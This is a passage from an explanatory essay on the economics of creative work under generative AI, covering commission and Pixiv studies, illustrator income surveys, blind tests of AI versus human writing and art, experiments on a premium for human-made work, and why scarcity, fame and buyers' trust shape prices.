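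In this study, "price" means the bottom of the range a customer offered when posting a job. Artists completed only about 35% of the orders. The average price of completed orders fell by 39%, and revenue from them nearly doubled.

An average price can also halve without any artist charging less for the same work. Suppose 10 customers each pay 1,000 yuan for a detailed drawing, and then 20 new customers each pay 250 yuan for a simple one. If the original 10 still pay 1,000 yuan each, the average price falls to 500 yuan, while orders triple and revenue rises by half.

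This probably explains much of what happened on Mihuashi, where customers order pictures either for personal use or with a commercial license. The average price of personal commissions fell by 63%, and their number rose about 19-fold from a low starting point. Commercial commissions became only 9% cheaper, and their number rose by 48%. Many of the personal customers were probably new and wanted simple drawings. Some artists may also have cut their fees for the same work, but the study doesn't compare jobs of equal difficulty, so it can't separate the two effects.

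Customers gained from cheaper pictures, and the website gained because it takes 5% of each payment. Most of the extra revenue went to artists who had joined before the leak. They won 97% of the completed orders afterward. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers using AI had not displaced established artists. But the data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, so newcomers had little time to build a reputation. The data also don't show which established artists were using the model.

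The results are less certain than the paper suggests, because it compares only two kinds of commission. Anything else that made anime characters popular that winter would look like an effect of AI. The paper reports standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty, of around a quadrillionth for the log changes. They are that small because the data are grouped into just two categories, so they don't show that the estimates are precise.

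Zhang and colleagues thought customers still needed artists because the models of the time couldn't make small changes to a picture. Newer models can revise a picture on request. A customer who would have paid an artist in 2022 to fix a generated drawing may no longer need one, so the growth in orders may not have lasted.

### Attention on Pixiv

The same model seems to have hurt illustrators on Pixiv, the world's largest website for sharing anime and manga art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) tracked more than 700,000 artists who had posted there before NovelAI released its image generator. It compared illustrators with comic artists, who were less exposed because early models couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. Soon after the release, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of new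 comics.

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The most prolific 1% cut back the most, by about 15%, while the less active half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched mainly to AI. Most of the AI pictures came from new illustrators, who each posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators each posted fewer than two.

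Human illustrators lost even more attention. Pixiv users bookmark the pictures they like, and the number of new bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. Looking at pictures on Pixiv is free, so this drop is more like a fall in sales than in price. Many artists rely on the site to find people who will later pay for a subscription or a commission, though bookmarks themselves are not income.

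The losses were largest in franchises where AI pictures were most common. Suppose people posted 100 illustrations of a franchise such as Pokémon each month before the release. For every 10 AI pictures that newcomers then added each month, its human-made pictures lost roughly another 11% of their bookmarks. This is fairly strong evidence that AI pictures drew viewers away, since a general change in how people used the site would probably have affected all franchises. Uploads also fell more in franchises with more AI pictures, but that relationship was weaker and could be due to chance.

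Illustrators whose usual subjects attracted the most AI pictures started to draw characters from more franchises. Those whose tags were most popular with AI users started to use such tags less often. Both changes would make their work a little harder to replace.

Kim and colleagues also report a larger fall in uploads, 14.3%, among illustrators who regularly link to websites where they sell their work. That fall is relative to comic artists who sell their work, and those artists posted more after the release. The paper's estimates imply that commercial illustrators reduced their uploads less than other illustrators did.

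Some artists may post less for reasons that have little to do with money. On Unsplash, a website where photographers give their pictures away, those whose work went into an AI training dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures than similar photographers, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. Lost sales are unlikely to explain much of that difference. A fall in output is therefore not a reliable sign of a fall in income, and the Pixiv study, which ends in March 2023, has no data on what artists earned.

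### What illustrators earn

US data show no general collapse in artists' earnings. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. Composers scored 0.70, animators 0.54 and dancers 0.04. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings followed similar paths in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. Employment grew more slowly in some high-scoring occupations in 2023, but the differences were modest.

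Artists' hours changed more clearly than their earnings. In census data, which include freelancers, artists in occupations more exposed to AI began working longer hours in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. Makridis, writing for the Association for Cultural Economics International, suggests that artists may be producing more drafts and experimenting more without being able to charge more. If so, they earn less per hour even though their annual income has held up. However, ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so something else may have started the increase in hours.

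The study is a weak test for illustrators because it ranks jobs by their exposure to language models, not image generators. An illustrator could get a low score and still lose most of their clients to Midjourney. If illustrators and composers both lost income, comparing them might show no effect. Artists' average earnings also leave out people who have given up art for another job.

Illustrators themselves report more damage. In March and April 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators, including illustrators and comic artists. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22% said AI had reduced their income over the past year, 9% said it had increased it, and 49% reported no change. A fifth of those who had lost income, or about 4% of all respondents, said their sales had at least halved.

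To explain their lost income, 40% said clients had replaced their work with AI, which was the most common explanation. Another 24% blamed competitors who used AI. One illustrator said companies were now using AI for generic icons and simple designs.

The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes a much larger survey, with 24,991 responses, for Japan's Freelance League. A smaller share reported losing income than in the Nikkei survey. The two surveys reached different people, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond to either, so the gap doesn't show that losses are growing.

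This larger survey gives the most direct evidence of falling fees. Some creators lost contracts, while others described clients who wanted the work sooner and for less money, and who often insisted that the creators use AI. A lower fee doesn't always mean lower hourly pay. The illustrator in the Nikkei survey estimated that AI could do a four-hour job in less than a tenth of the time. An artist who finished the job in 24 minutes could accept a 90% lower fee and still earn as much per hour, but would need ten times as many jobs to fill the day. The 62.9% of creators in the Freelance League's survey who don't use AI and don't plan to wouldn't save that time. Clients who know how fast AI works may also decide to do the job themselves.

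### Which pictures have become cheaper?

Fees have fallen most clearly for simple commissions, such as a character drawing for personal use or a basic icon. Customers in China were offering less for such drawings within months of the NovelAI leak, although many may have been asking for less work. Japanese illustrators now report that clients are pushing fees down. The price has fallen furthest, almost to zero, for pictures that people once bought and now generate themselves.

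Fewer ordinary stock pictures are being sold, but their price has not fallen so far. Cutting it would probably not win back many of the customers who have turned to AI, because even at half Shutterstock's current price, a download would cost about seven times as much as generating a picture. The customers who remain presumably have some reason to prefer a library, such as saving time or avoiding legal risk, so a discount would mostly go to people who would have paid full price anyway. This resembles the logit market in which some readers turn to a chatbot, where sales also fall but the price holds.

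Getty's business with large companies has held up best, probably in part because its library includes news and sports photographs, which have to show what actually happened. Pictures of real products and brands are similarly protected. Commercial illustration also kept most of its price on Mihuashi, but that evidence dates from the winter of 2022–23, and Japanese illustrators now say companies are among the clients replacing them.

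Comics were relatively safe in 2022 because image models couldn't draw the same character twice, but that protection shrinks as the models improve. A news photograph is better protected because even a perfect imitation would not be a record of the event.

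## Do buyers pay more for work made by a person?

Thompson and Imas expect human work to keep its price because people care who made it. Whether people like AI work when they don't know its source is a separate question from whether learning the source changes what they pay. Readers could prefer an AI story in a blind test and still refuse to buy it once they learn its source. What people say they value may also differ from what they buy, since someone who insists that only human stories matter could still choose whichever story is cheaper.

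### Blind tests of fiction

Tuhin Chakrabarty, who also worked on the Kindle sales study, had already compared AI with trained writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs $75 a passage to imitate 50 famous authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in up to 450 words. Three AI models received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

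The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's books. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
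| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives most of these results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Because every vote for one passage is a vote against the other, the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. The general readers' ratio of 5.42 for the quality of fine-tuned writing looks like a preference of more than five to one, but they chose the AI passage 70% of the time, or 2.3 to one. The table's percentages for prompted models are calculated from the square roots of their odds ratios.

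General readers also disagreed with one another about which passages were better. Their agreement on the quality of the fine-tuned passages was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. As long as readers' tastes differ, a human writer can still find buyers even if AI wins most comparisons.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, before any editing. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Pangram, the detector used in both Kindle studies, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Unless Pangram has since become better at detecting fine-tuned models, novels written this way would count as human-written in those studies.

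The human competition was weaker than it sounds. Atwood and Han Kang did not take part, and their imitators had to follow a detailed description of what should happen in the passage. A 450-word passage also tests sentences much more than plot. Russell and colleagues found that even after editing had removed differences of style, a program could tell AI stories from human ones by their narrative choices, scoring 93.9% on a standard measure of accuracy. A reader may notice those choices over a whole novel but not over a page. However, the models in the test date from 2024, and current ones write better.

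Larger but less controlled tests give similar results. More than 86,000 readers took a quiz that The New York Times published in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. With that many readers, there is very little sampling error, but they all judged the same few pairs of passages. Leddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that Claude chose the human passages as well as writing the AI versions, that some of the human passages were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of them immediately. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read called the quiz "a deeply defective experiment" but thought its conclusion was probably right, because in his view most people have trouble identifying well-prompted AI writing and probably think it reads better.

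The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a fairer contest between four stories by established authors and four by AI, each about 350 words long. The 964 people who voted could not reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Few novelists make their living from stories this short, so the result is also better evidence about prose than about books.

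### Blind tests of pictures

The best large test of pictures is one Scott Alexander ran on his blog in late 2024. He showed readers 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and asked them to say which were which and to name a favorite. The human works ranged from fifteenth-century panels to recent digital illustration, and people who make AI art submitted the AI ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyzed the answers of all 11,123 participants in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). The median participant got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and the two most popular favorites were both AI pictures.

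People who said they disliked AI art often chose it anyway when they couldn't see the source. Among those with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% of favorites were AI pictures, slightly below the 52% expected from choosing at random. Among those with the most positive opinion, the figure was 60%.

Chen and colleagues also found that people tend to believe a person made whatever they like best. Respondents judged their own favorite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was similar whether a person or AI had made the favorite. In every group, from those who hated AI art to those who loved it, between a third and two-fifths of people chose as their favorite an AI picture that they thought a person had made.

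This may be because people enjoy a picture more when they believe a person made it, or because they take their enjoyment as evidence that a person did. Alexander's readers chose a favorite after judging all the pictures, which leaves both possibilities open. But the same pattern appeared in an experiment with poems, reanalyzed by Chen and colleagues, in which people rated each poem before guessing its author. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a person had written it.

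Buyers' preference for human work doesn't automatically benefit human sellers. Without reliable labels, some of the extra money buyers would pay for human pictures will go to people who generated AI pictures.

### Ratings, promises and payments

Researchers measure the value of a label by asking people to rate a work, asking what they would pay for it, or having them actually pay. These methods can give different results.

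Someone who thinks that AI companies have treated writers badly can give an AI story a low rating without losing anything, even after enjoying it. Ratings also cover qualities, such as authenticity, that may matter little to a person who just wants to know how the story ends. Hypothetical prices have a similar weakness, because people can show support for novelists by saying they would pay $3 more for a novel written by a person, without having to pay it.

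In an incentivized experiment, choices have real financial consequences. The usual method, named after the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, asks people for the most they would pay and then draws a price at random. They buy the product at that price if it is no higher than their limit. Suppose a story is worth 20 cents to you. If you give your limit as 30 cents, you might have to pay 27, and if you give it as 10, you might miss the chance to buy the story for 15, so you do best by answering truthfully. Sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid work for the same reason.

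People may sincerely rate one work above another and still pay very little more for it. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate text from four AI models and bid for access to the models. The participants had consistent preferences about style, but there was no statistically significant link between how good they thought the writing was and how much they bid. Ratings do predict payments for stories and games in the experiments described below, so this result may be particular to chatbots, or to a small sample. Even where the link exists, a slightly better rating adds almost nothing to the price if a much better one adds only a few cents.

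### What an AI label does to ratings

People usually rate a work lower if they believe AI made it. In a series of experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, readers rated ChatGPT's creative writing an average of 6.2% lower when told that AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when the label credited AI.

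Labels have this effect even when they are false. For *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 write its own versions of passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one small incident in many styles. They showed both versions to 556 people with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The participants favored passages labeled as human-written, and so did 13 AI models given the same test.

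In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a 200-word story by Claude and attributed it to "J. Taylor", to Claude or to nobody. On a seven-point scale, the story scored an average of 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with Claude's. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't contradict the Michigan finding, because the 4% drop is close to the Michigan average and the sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. The story scored lowest, at 4.37, when no author was named, which the researchers had not expected and which may also be due to chance.

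The label changed beliefs about effort much more. Readers guessed that J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on the story and Claude about 6. Those who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. But if believing in the effort caused the enjoyment, Claude's name should have reduced enjoyment by 0.6 to 1 point, by Todasco and Cesare's estimates, and it fell by only about 0.2. A likelier explanation is that people who like a story assume somebody worked hard on it, just as people who like a picture assume somebody painted it.

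According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that people rated human content more highly when they knew its source, but didn't rate AI content any lower. If that is right, a "made by a person" label on a novel would help its author more than an "AI-generated" label on competing books. The finding would also fit Thompson's argument that plentiful AI art makes human art more desirable.

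*Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton et al., 2023) found a more specific version of this effect. Participants valued art that an artist had made with AI's help less than purely human art, but they gave the artist more credit if they had first thought about art that AI made alone. The paper concluded that artists who use AI can benefit from inviting that comparison, though the benefit it measured was credit for the work, not income.

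### Paying to finish a story

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether lower ratings lead to lower payments. In December 2024, they introduced 654 Americans to the author Jason Brown and gave them a story "representative of Jason Brown's writing". GPT-4 had written it, and half of the participants were told this before they began. The story follows a writing professor who is struggling with the rise of AI. The researchers interrupted it just as the professor starts to answer a student's email, then asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending and how many minutes of typing they would do for it.

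The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest effects on authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But the average payment was about 18 cents in both groups, with a difference of only 0.2 cents. The time people were willing to work differed by less than 2%, and their reading time differed by no more than about 2%. People who believed AI wrote the story were a little less likely to remember a detail from it, so they may have read it less carefully.

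Asked afterward, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, usually because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Only 1.5% said the same of AI writing. Participants who said they valued human writing more rated the AI-labeled story half a standard deviation lower, but the label barely affected what they paid. Abel and Johnson concluded that many consumers seem "unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are" (quoted in Porter, 2025, *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*).

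That conclusion is a little too strong. In the same data, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher paid 4.8 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in rating should lower the payment by about 1.3 cents, or 8%. The experiment could reliably rule out only a fall in payment of more than 0.18 standard deviations, roughly 15% of the average. The ratings and the payments therefore may not conflict. An AI label could easily reduce payments by the 8% that the ratings predict without an experiment of this size detecting it.

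The timing of the price question also favored AI. Readers had spent a few minutes on the story before they named a price, and they wanted to know what the professor would do. Someone who avoids AI fiction would more often reject it in the shop, before reading any of it. Abel and Johnson tried to allow for this by recording reading time from the start, but participants were paid to take part and could not choose another story.

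### Paying to play a game

In the most recent experiment, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people made products as well as buying them. It recruited 1,025 Americans for three studies built around simple computer games. Some participants were given a plain black-and-white game, such as one with falling blocks, and had three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent to improve it. A language model also designed games by itself, sending a single instruction to the same agent without testing the result. Other participants then named the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a redesigned game instead of the plain one.

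In the first study, people would pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for games designed by amateurs. Games by 180 people who work in creative industries did better than the amateurs' but still worse than the AI's. The researchers found no group of outstanding human designers whose games beat the AI's top ones. Before they saw what the AI could do, the amateurs expected to beat it by 9 cents and the professionals by 17.

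Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a person or AI had designed each game and left others to guess. Buyers who had to guess could not tell the games apart. They gave the AI's games a 59.3% chance of being human and the human ones 58.2%. They would pay an average of 6.8 cents more for the AI's games across the studies, and buyers who knew the source would pay 6.0 cents more. Telling buyers the source therefore raised what they would pay for human games, relative to the AI's, by about 0.8 cents, which could be due to chance. Whether buyers believed that their money would go to the human designer made no difference.

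As with the story, the result is less certain than "no" suggests. The reported figures are consistent with the label being worth anywhere from 7 cents in favor of human designers, nearly a fifth of the price of their games, to about 5 cents against them.

A bigger limitation is that the label described the human games as the work of a participant "who worked with an AI", and the AI agent had written all the code. Buyers were choosing between AI games with a person's ideas and AI games without them, and someone who wants handmade games might see little difference. Still, Horton and co-authors expected almost exactly this comparison to favor the human partner, and the designers earned no detectable extra money. Many self-published novelists now work with AI in a similar way.

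People also played the games for only around a minute, knew nothing about the designers, and would never see their work again. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as books and music.

### Bidding for prints

In the autumn of 2024, Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, set out to auction small art prints, which people might keep, to 240 people in a laboratory. They used only pictures whose source people could not guess, so that any difference in the bids would come from what the bidders had learned about the artist. They titled the resulting paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

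The experiment's plan allowed for 60 people in each group. With groups of that size and bids that varied so widely, it could reliably detect a premium for human prints only if the premium was about £1.20 or more. That is a lot for a small print, so bidders could have cared somewhat about the artist without the experiment detecting it.

The team and Timo Heinrich designed a larger version for the summer of 2026. According to the plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), about 250 people in each group would have £12 to spend on either prints or mugs with a haiku on them. The human pictures came from art students and museum or library collections, and the human haiku came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of old texts. For every human picture, the researchers would find an AI one that people valued about equally when they didn't know the source. The auctions could detect a premium of about 58p, and the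 team predicted that people would bid less for AI work on both products. TUHH's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced the finished paper in July without giving its results.

Matching the pictures this way isolates the effect of the label, but it leaves out some of what makes human art worth buying. A picture that only a particular person would have painted is easy to recognize as human work, so it would never reach the auction.

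### Do 73% of people really pay more?

A survey published in April 2026 appears to contradict all these experiments. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) report that 72.9% of respondents were willing to pay more for human-made creative work, and describe this as evidence of a significant economic premium.

The percentage represents 51 of 70 people, most of them students, who answered yes to a single question. Nobody paid anything or named an amount, so someone who would pay one cent more counts the same as someone who would pay double. Before answering, participants had also looked at human and AI works alongside material meant to draw attention to effort, such as videos of the artist at work. In Abel and Johnson's larger and more representative sample, the share who said they would pay more was half as large. Those participants had just named a real price and could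 say that the author made no difference to it.

The survey suggests that showing videos of the creative process may help sell human work. Respondents picked these videos most often as a sign of effort, ahead of time records and written explanations. Very few buyers in the payment experiments saw anything like that. Most read only one sentence about the source, which told them little about the artist.

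People may also pay more when others can see what they bought. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* draws a comparison with a silver spoon that the economist Thorstein Veblen described in 1899. Once people know that a craftsman made the spoon, they value it more than a machine-made one that looks the same, partly because owning it displays wealth. Participants in the story and game experiments chose in private, so they had no one to impress. Visitors can see a painting on a living-room wall, but almost no one sees which e-books a person has bought.

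### How large is the human premium?

The table shows how much more people seem to pay for otherwise identical work when they know a person made it. The upper limits are approximate.

| Product | Best estimate of the premium | Largest premium the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ending of a short story | About zero | About 15% |
| A minute of a simple game | About 2% | Nearly 20% |
| Small art print | No clear premium | About £1.20 a print |
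| Print with only one copy | Perhaps 19% | Unknown |
| Novel by a favorite author, commission or original painting | Unknown | Unknown |

The 19% is calculated from the bidding that Imas describes, assuming that human and AI prints were worth the same when many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of the human print by 44% and the AI print by 21%, which would make the unique human print worth 19% more than the unique AI one. Novelty can also raise the price of an AI work if it is famous enough. A portrait of Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot, sold for $1.08 million in November 2024, according to Columbia Business School, and the buyer knew that no person had painted it.

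For an ordinary e-book, even a premium at the top of the range would not protect the author for long. Suppose readers would pay 15% more for a $5 novel if they knew that a person wrote it. The seller of an equally good AI novel could cancel that advantage by charging $4.25. If both novels cost $5, the earlier logit example implies that readers would choose the human one about 1.2 times as often, but an original in that example had to be chosen 1,000 times as often to keep its earnings.

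Readers waiting for a favorite author's next book want a book by that author, not just any novel by a person. They want the author's style, which AI can copy. Schweidel (2024), in *Generative AI and Artists*, reports that people were willing to pay more for products with an AI-generated picture when the prompt named an artist. Abel and Johnson's readers also paid as much for a story they knew was an imitation of Jason Brown as for one they thought he had written, though probably few of them were fans. Fans also pay because they are attached to one writer and to a story that only that writer can officially continue, but none of these experiments offered people a writer they already loved.

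## What stays scarce when works are unlimited?

People who reject the claim that creative work will become worthless often point to things AI can't multiply. AI can produce any number of pictures in the style of Gustav Klimt, but it can't produce another painting that Klimt touched, make an unknown author famous, or give readers more hours in the day. These people accept that text and image files may cost almost nothing, and they expect buyers to spend their money on what stays scarce.

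Scarcity supports a price only if enough people want the scarce thing. A child's drawing is as unique as a Klimt painting, but few people outside the family would pay for it.

### Original objects

In 1935 the critic Walter Benjamin wrote *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, an essay about how photography and film were changing art. He argued that an original has an "aura", an authority that comes from existing in one place and having its own history. A perfect reproduction lacks that history, and Benjamin expected mass reproduction to weaken the aura of art in general. He partly welcomed this because it would free art from ritual and open it to a mass public.

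Benjamin was writing about how people experience art, and the prices of originals have not followed the pattern he described. Reproductions made some paintings famous, and fame made the originals more expensive. In November 2025 a buyer at Sotheby's paid $236.4 million for Klimt's portrait of Elisabeth Lederer, when anyone could generate a Klimt-style portrait for pennies. Benjamin also thought it made no sense to ask for the "authentic" print of a photograph, since one negative can yield many. Collectors later decided that some prints were more authentic than others, and in 2022 one paid $12.4 million for an early print of Man Ray's *Le Violon d'Ingres*.

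In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom examined why people value an original artwork above a perfect duplicate. In five experiments, they asked people to imagine that somebody had duplicated a painting or an ordinary object, such as a piece of furniture. Two beliefs helped explain the preference for original artworks. One was that the original was a unique creative performance, while the duplicate only repeated it. The other was that the artist's physical contact had left something of the artist in the object. The participants spent no money, but auction prices are consistent with these findings.

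A printed AI picture has little of either quality, since it takes seconds to generate and nobody works on it by hand. This may be why, in the experiment Imas describes, being the only copy added about half as much value to AI prints as to human-made ones.

Sales figures don't suggest that AI pictures have replaced originals. Global art sales fell by 12% in 2024, to $57.5 billion, according to the art market report by Art Basel and UBS. But the sharpest fall was in works costing more than $10 million, which nobody would replace with an AI print. The number of works sold rose by 3%, and the smallest dealers, whose pictures an AI print could most easily replace, reported growth.

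None of this helps novelists much. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in *Languages of Art* (1968) that a forged painting is not the real work, but any accurate copy of a novel is. A reader with a 99-cent e-book of *Emma* has the whole of *Emma*. Novelists can sell signed copies and decorated hardbacks, but readers buy these extras because they already love the book or its author.

### Things that were hard to copy in 2008

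Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, made the best-known version of the scarcity argument in the essay *Better Than Free* (2008). The internet had made copies free, so Kelly advised creators to sell what a copy doesn't include. The essay lists eight such things: immediacy, personalization, interpretation, authenticity, accessibility, embodiment, patronage and findability.

AI has weakened that list, because Kelly assumed that only copying had become cheap. Personalization was worth selling when a person had to do it, but a chatbot can now write a story about a reader's own dog. Interpretation, such as help with understanding a difficult text, has also become cheap. Immediacy meant getting a new work on its release day, but a reader who generates a story doesn't have to wait for a release.

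Scarce physical objects have kept their value better. At the Art Basel fair in Miami Beach in December 2025, the digital artist Beeple showed robot dogs that photographed visitors, altered the pictures with AI and printed them. Visitors could take the prints home for free, while collectors paid $100,000 for each dog.

Patronage means that fans pay because they want to support the artist. Kelly's example was Radiohead, which let fans choose the price of a new album in 2007. Kelly put the average payment at about $5 a download. The research firm comScore estimated that 62% of downloaders paid nothing, although the band disputed its figures. Either way, Radiohead already had millions of fans, whereas a new band would have had few to ask.

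Being easy to find matters most when there is so much new work, because nobody buys a book they have never heard of. But readers' attention is an asset only for authors who already have it. It is scarce for every author, so they compete for it and often pay for advertising to get it.

### Why a few names earn most

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why audiences gather around a few people. He started from the observation that quantity doesn't make up for lower quality. Hearing ten mediocre singers doesn't add up to hearing one great one. Before recordings, a great singer could fill only one hall a night, which left audiences for the others. Once a singer can reach everyone at almost no extra cost, a slightly better one can take most of the market, so small differences in talent produce huge differences in income.

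Moshe Adler showed in *Stardom and Talent* (1985) that stars can emerge even if everyone is equally talented. People enjoy art more when they know about it and can discuss it with others, which is easier when the art is already popular. An artist who gets slightly ahead by luck therefore tends to pull further ahead.

A novel that everyone is reading can survive free competition from an equally good one if readers value having read the same books as their friends. Suppose, as an invented example, that reading either of two novels is worth $5 to a reader, plus 50 cents for each friend who has read the same one. The human novel costs $4. The AI novel is free, but none of the reader's friends have read it. After subtracting the price, the AI novel is worth $5 to the reader and the human novel is worth $1 plus 50 cents for each friend who has read it, so the reader gains more from the human novel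 only if more than eight friends have read it. If only three have, the reader is better off with the free one.

Adler's mechanism has experimental support. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published a study in which 14,341 people could download unknown songs. The researchers put some participants into eight separate groups, where they could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more dominant when people could see these counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

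Book sales were very unequal before ChatGPT. The sales tracker BookScan counted 45,571 new print titles from the ten largest US trade publishers over the year to August 2022. Only 163 of them sold 100,000 copies or more, and about two-thirds sold fewer than 1,000.

The value of an author's name is clearest when the name changes and the text stays the same. In 2013 a crime novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith had sold about 1,500 hardback copies in Britain when a newspaper revealed that Galbraith was J. K. Rowling. The book soon topped Amazon's bestseller list. In 2022 the fantasy writer Brandon Sanderson raised $41.7 million from about 185,000 people for four novels that none of them had read. Cheap AI text does little to threaten either author directly, because both sell their names as well as their text.

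This reply protects the 163 titles far better than the other 45,000, because most novelists don't have a name that sells books. It is also limited because a name doesn't have to belong to one writer, or to any. Ghostwriters have produced the Hardy Boys mysteries as "Franklin W. Dixon" since 1927, and children who loved the series looked for the next Dixon. Coral Hart publishes AI novels under 21 pen names, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. If readers come to follow one of those names, it will be as scarce as any other author's.

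### What collectors pay for AI art

Auctions test whether AI art can hold a price when somebody limits the supply. In October 2018, Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a print by the French group Obvious, for $432,500, more than 40 times its high estimate. A year later, Sotheby's sold a companion portrait from the same invented family for $25,000, 94% less. Most of the first portrait's price apparently came from its being first, rather than from the picture itself.

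Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, in February and March 2025. More than 6,000 people signed a letter asking it to cancel, mainly because many image models had been trained on artists' work without permission. The sale raised $728,784, somewhat more than Christie's had expected, and 28 of the 34 lots sold. An animated work by Refik Anadol, who had already shown at New York's Museum of Modern Art, sold for $277,200, or 38% of the total. The other 27 works sold for an average of about $17,000.

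These prices are far from zero, although each artist could have generated thousands more pictures. Collectors were paying for the artist's reputation and a promise not to flood the market, as buyers of limited-edition photographs do. But the market is tiny. The Klimt portrait sold for more than 300 times the total of the entire sale. In September 2025, Christie's closed its digital art department and moved such works into its general sales of modern art.

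### Scarcity by declaration

The market for non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, tested a more extreme idea, that people would pay for a record of ownership even when anyone can copy the work. An NFT is an entry in a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that records who owns a particular item, usually a digital picture. Only one person owns the token. In March 2021 Christie's sold an NFT of a collage by Beeple for $69.3 million.

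Most of the market then collapsed. DappRadar, a firm that tracked blockchain data, put trading in art NFTs at $2.9 billion in 2021 and $23.8 million in the first quarter of 2025, an annual rate 97% lower. In 2023 the website dappGambl found that 69,795 of 73,257 NFT collections had a market value of zero. An NFT of the first tweet by Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey sold for $2.9 million in 2021, and a year later the best offer in a resale auction was about $280.

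The tokens were as scarce after the crash as before it. Many people had bought them to resell, so demand disappeared once buyers stopped expecting prices to rise. Each token was unique only in the way that each novel is. Anyone could issue another million, and buyers who didn't care which one they owned had endless substitutes. The main exceptions support Adler's theory. CryptoPunks, an early, famous set of 10,000 small portraits, still sold for tens of thousands of dollars each in 2025 because collectors agreed that they mattered.

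A novelist who offers 100 numbered copies of an e-book is in a weak position unless at least 100 people already want the novelist's work.

### When buyers cannot tell human work from AI work

AI also can't supply human authorship, but sellers can profit from it only if buyers believe that a person made the work. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, used second-hand cars to show that when buyers can't tell good products from bad, they won't pay more for the good ones, so sellers of good products may leave the market.

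Suppose readers would pay $10 for a novel written by a person and $4 for one written by AI, but can't tell them apart. If half of the novels on sale are human, a reader offers the average, $7. A writer who needs $8 a copy to make the work worthwhile quits, even though readers would have paid $10 for that book. With fewer human novels on sale, the average novel is worth less, so readers offer less and more writers quit.

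The table shows this process for 100 human and 100 AI novels, assuming that 40 of the writers need $8, 30 need $6.50, 20 need $5.50 and 10 would accept $4.

| Human novels | AI novels | What readers offer | Writers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $7.00 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | $6.25 | 30 |
| 30 | 100 | $5.38 | 20 |
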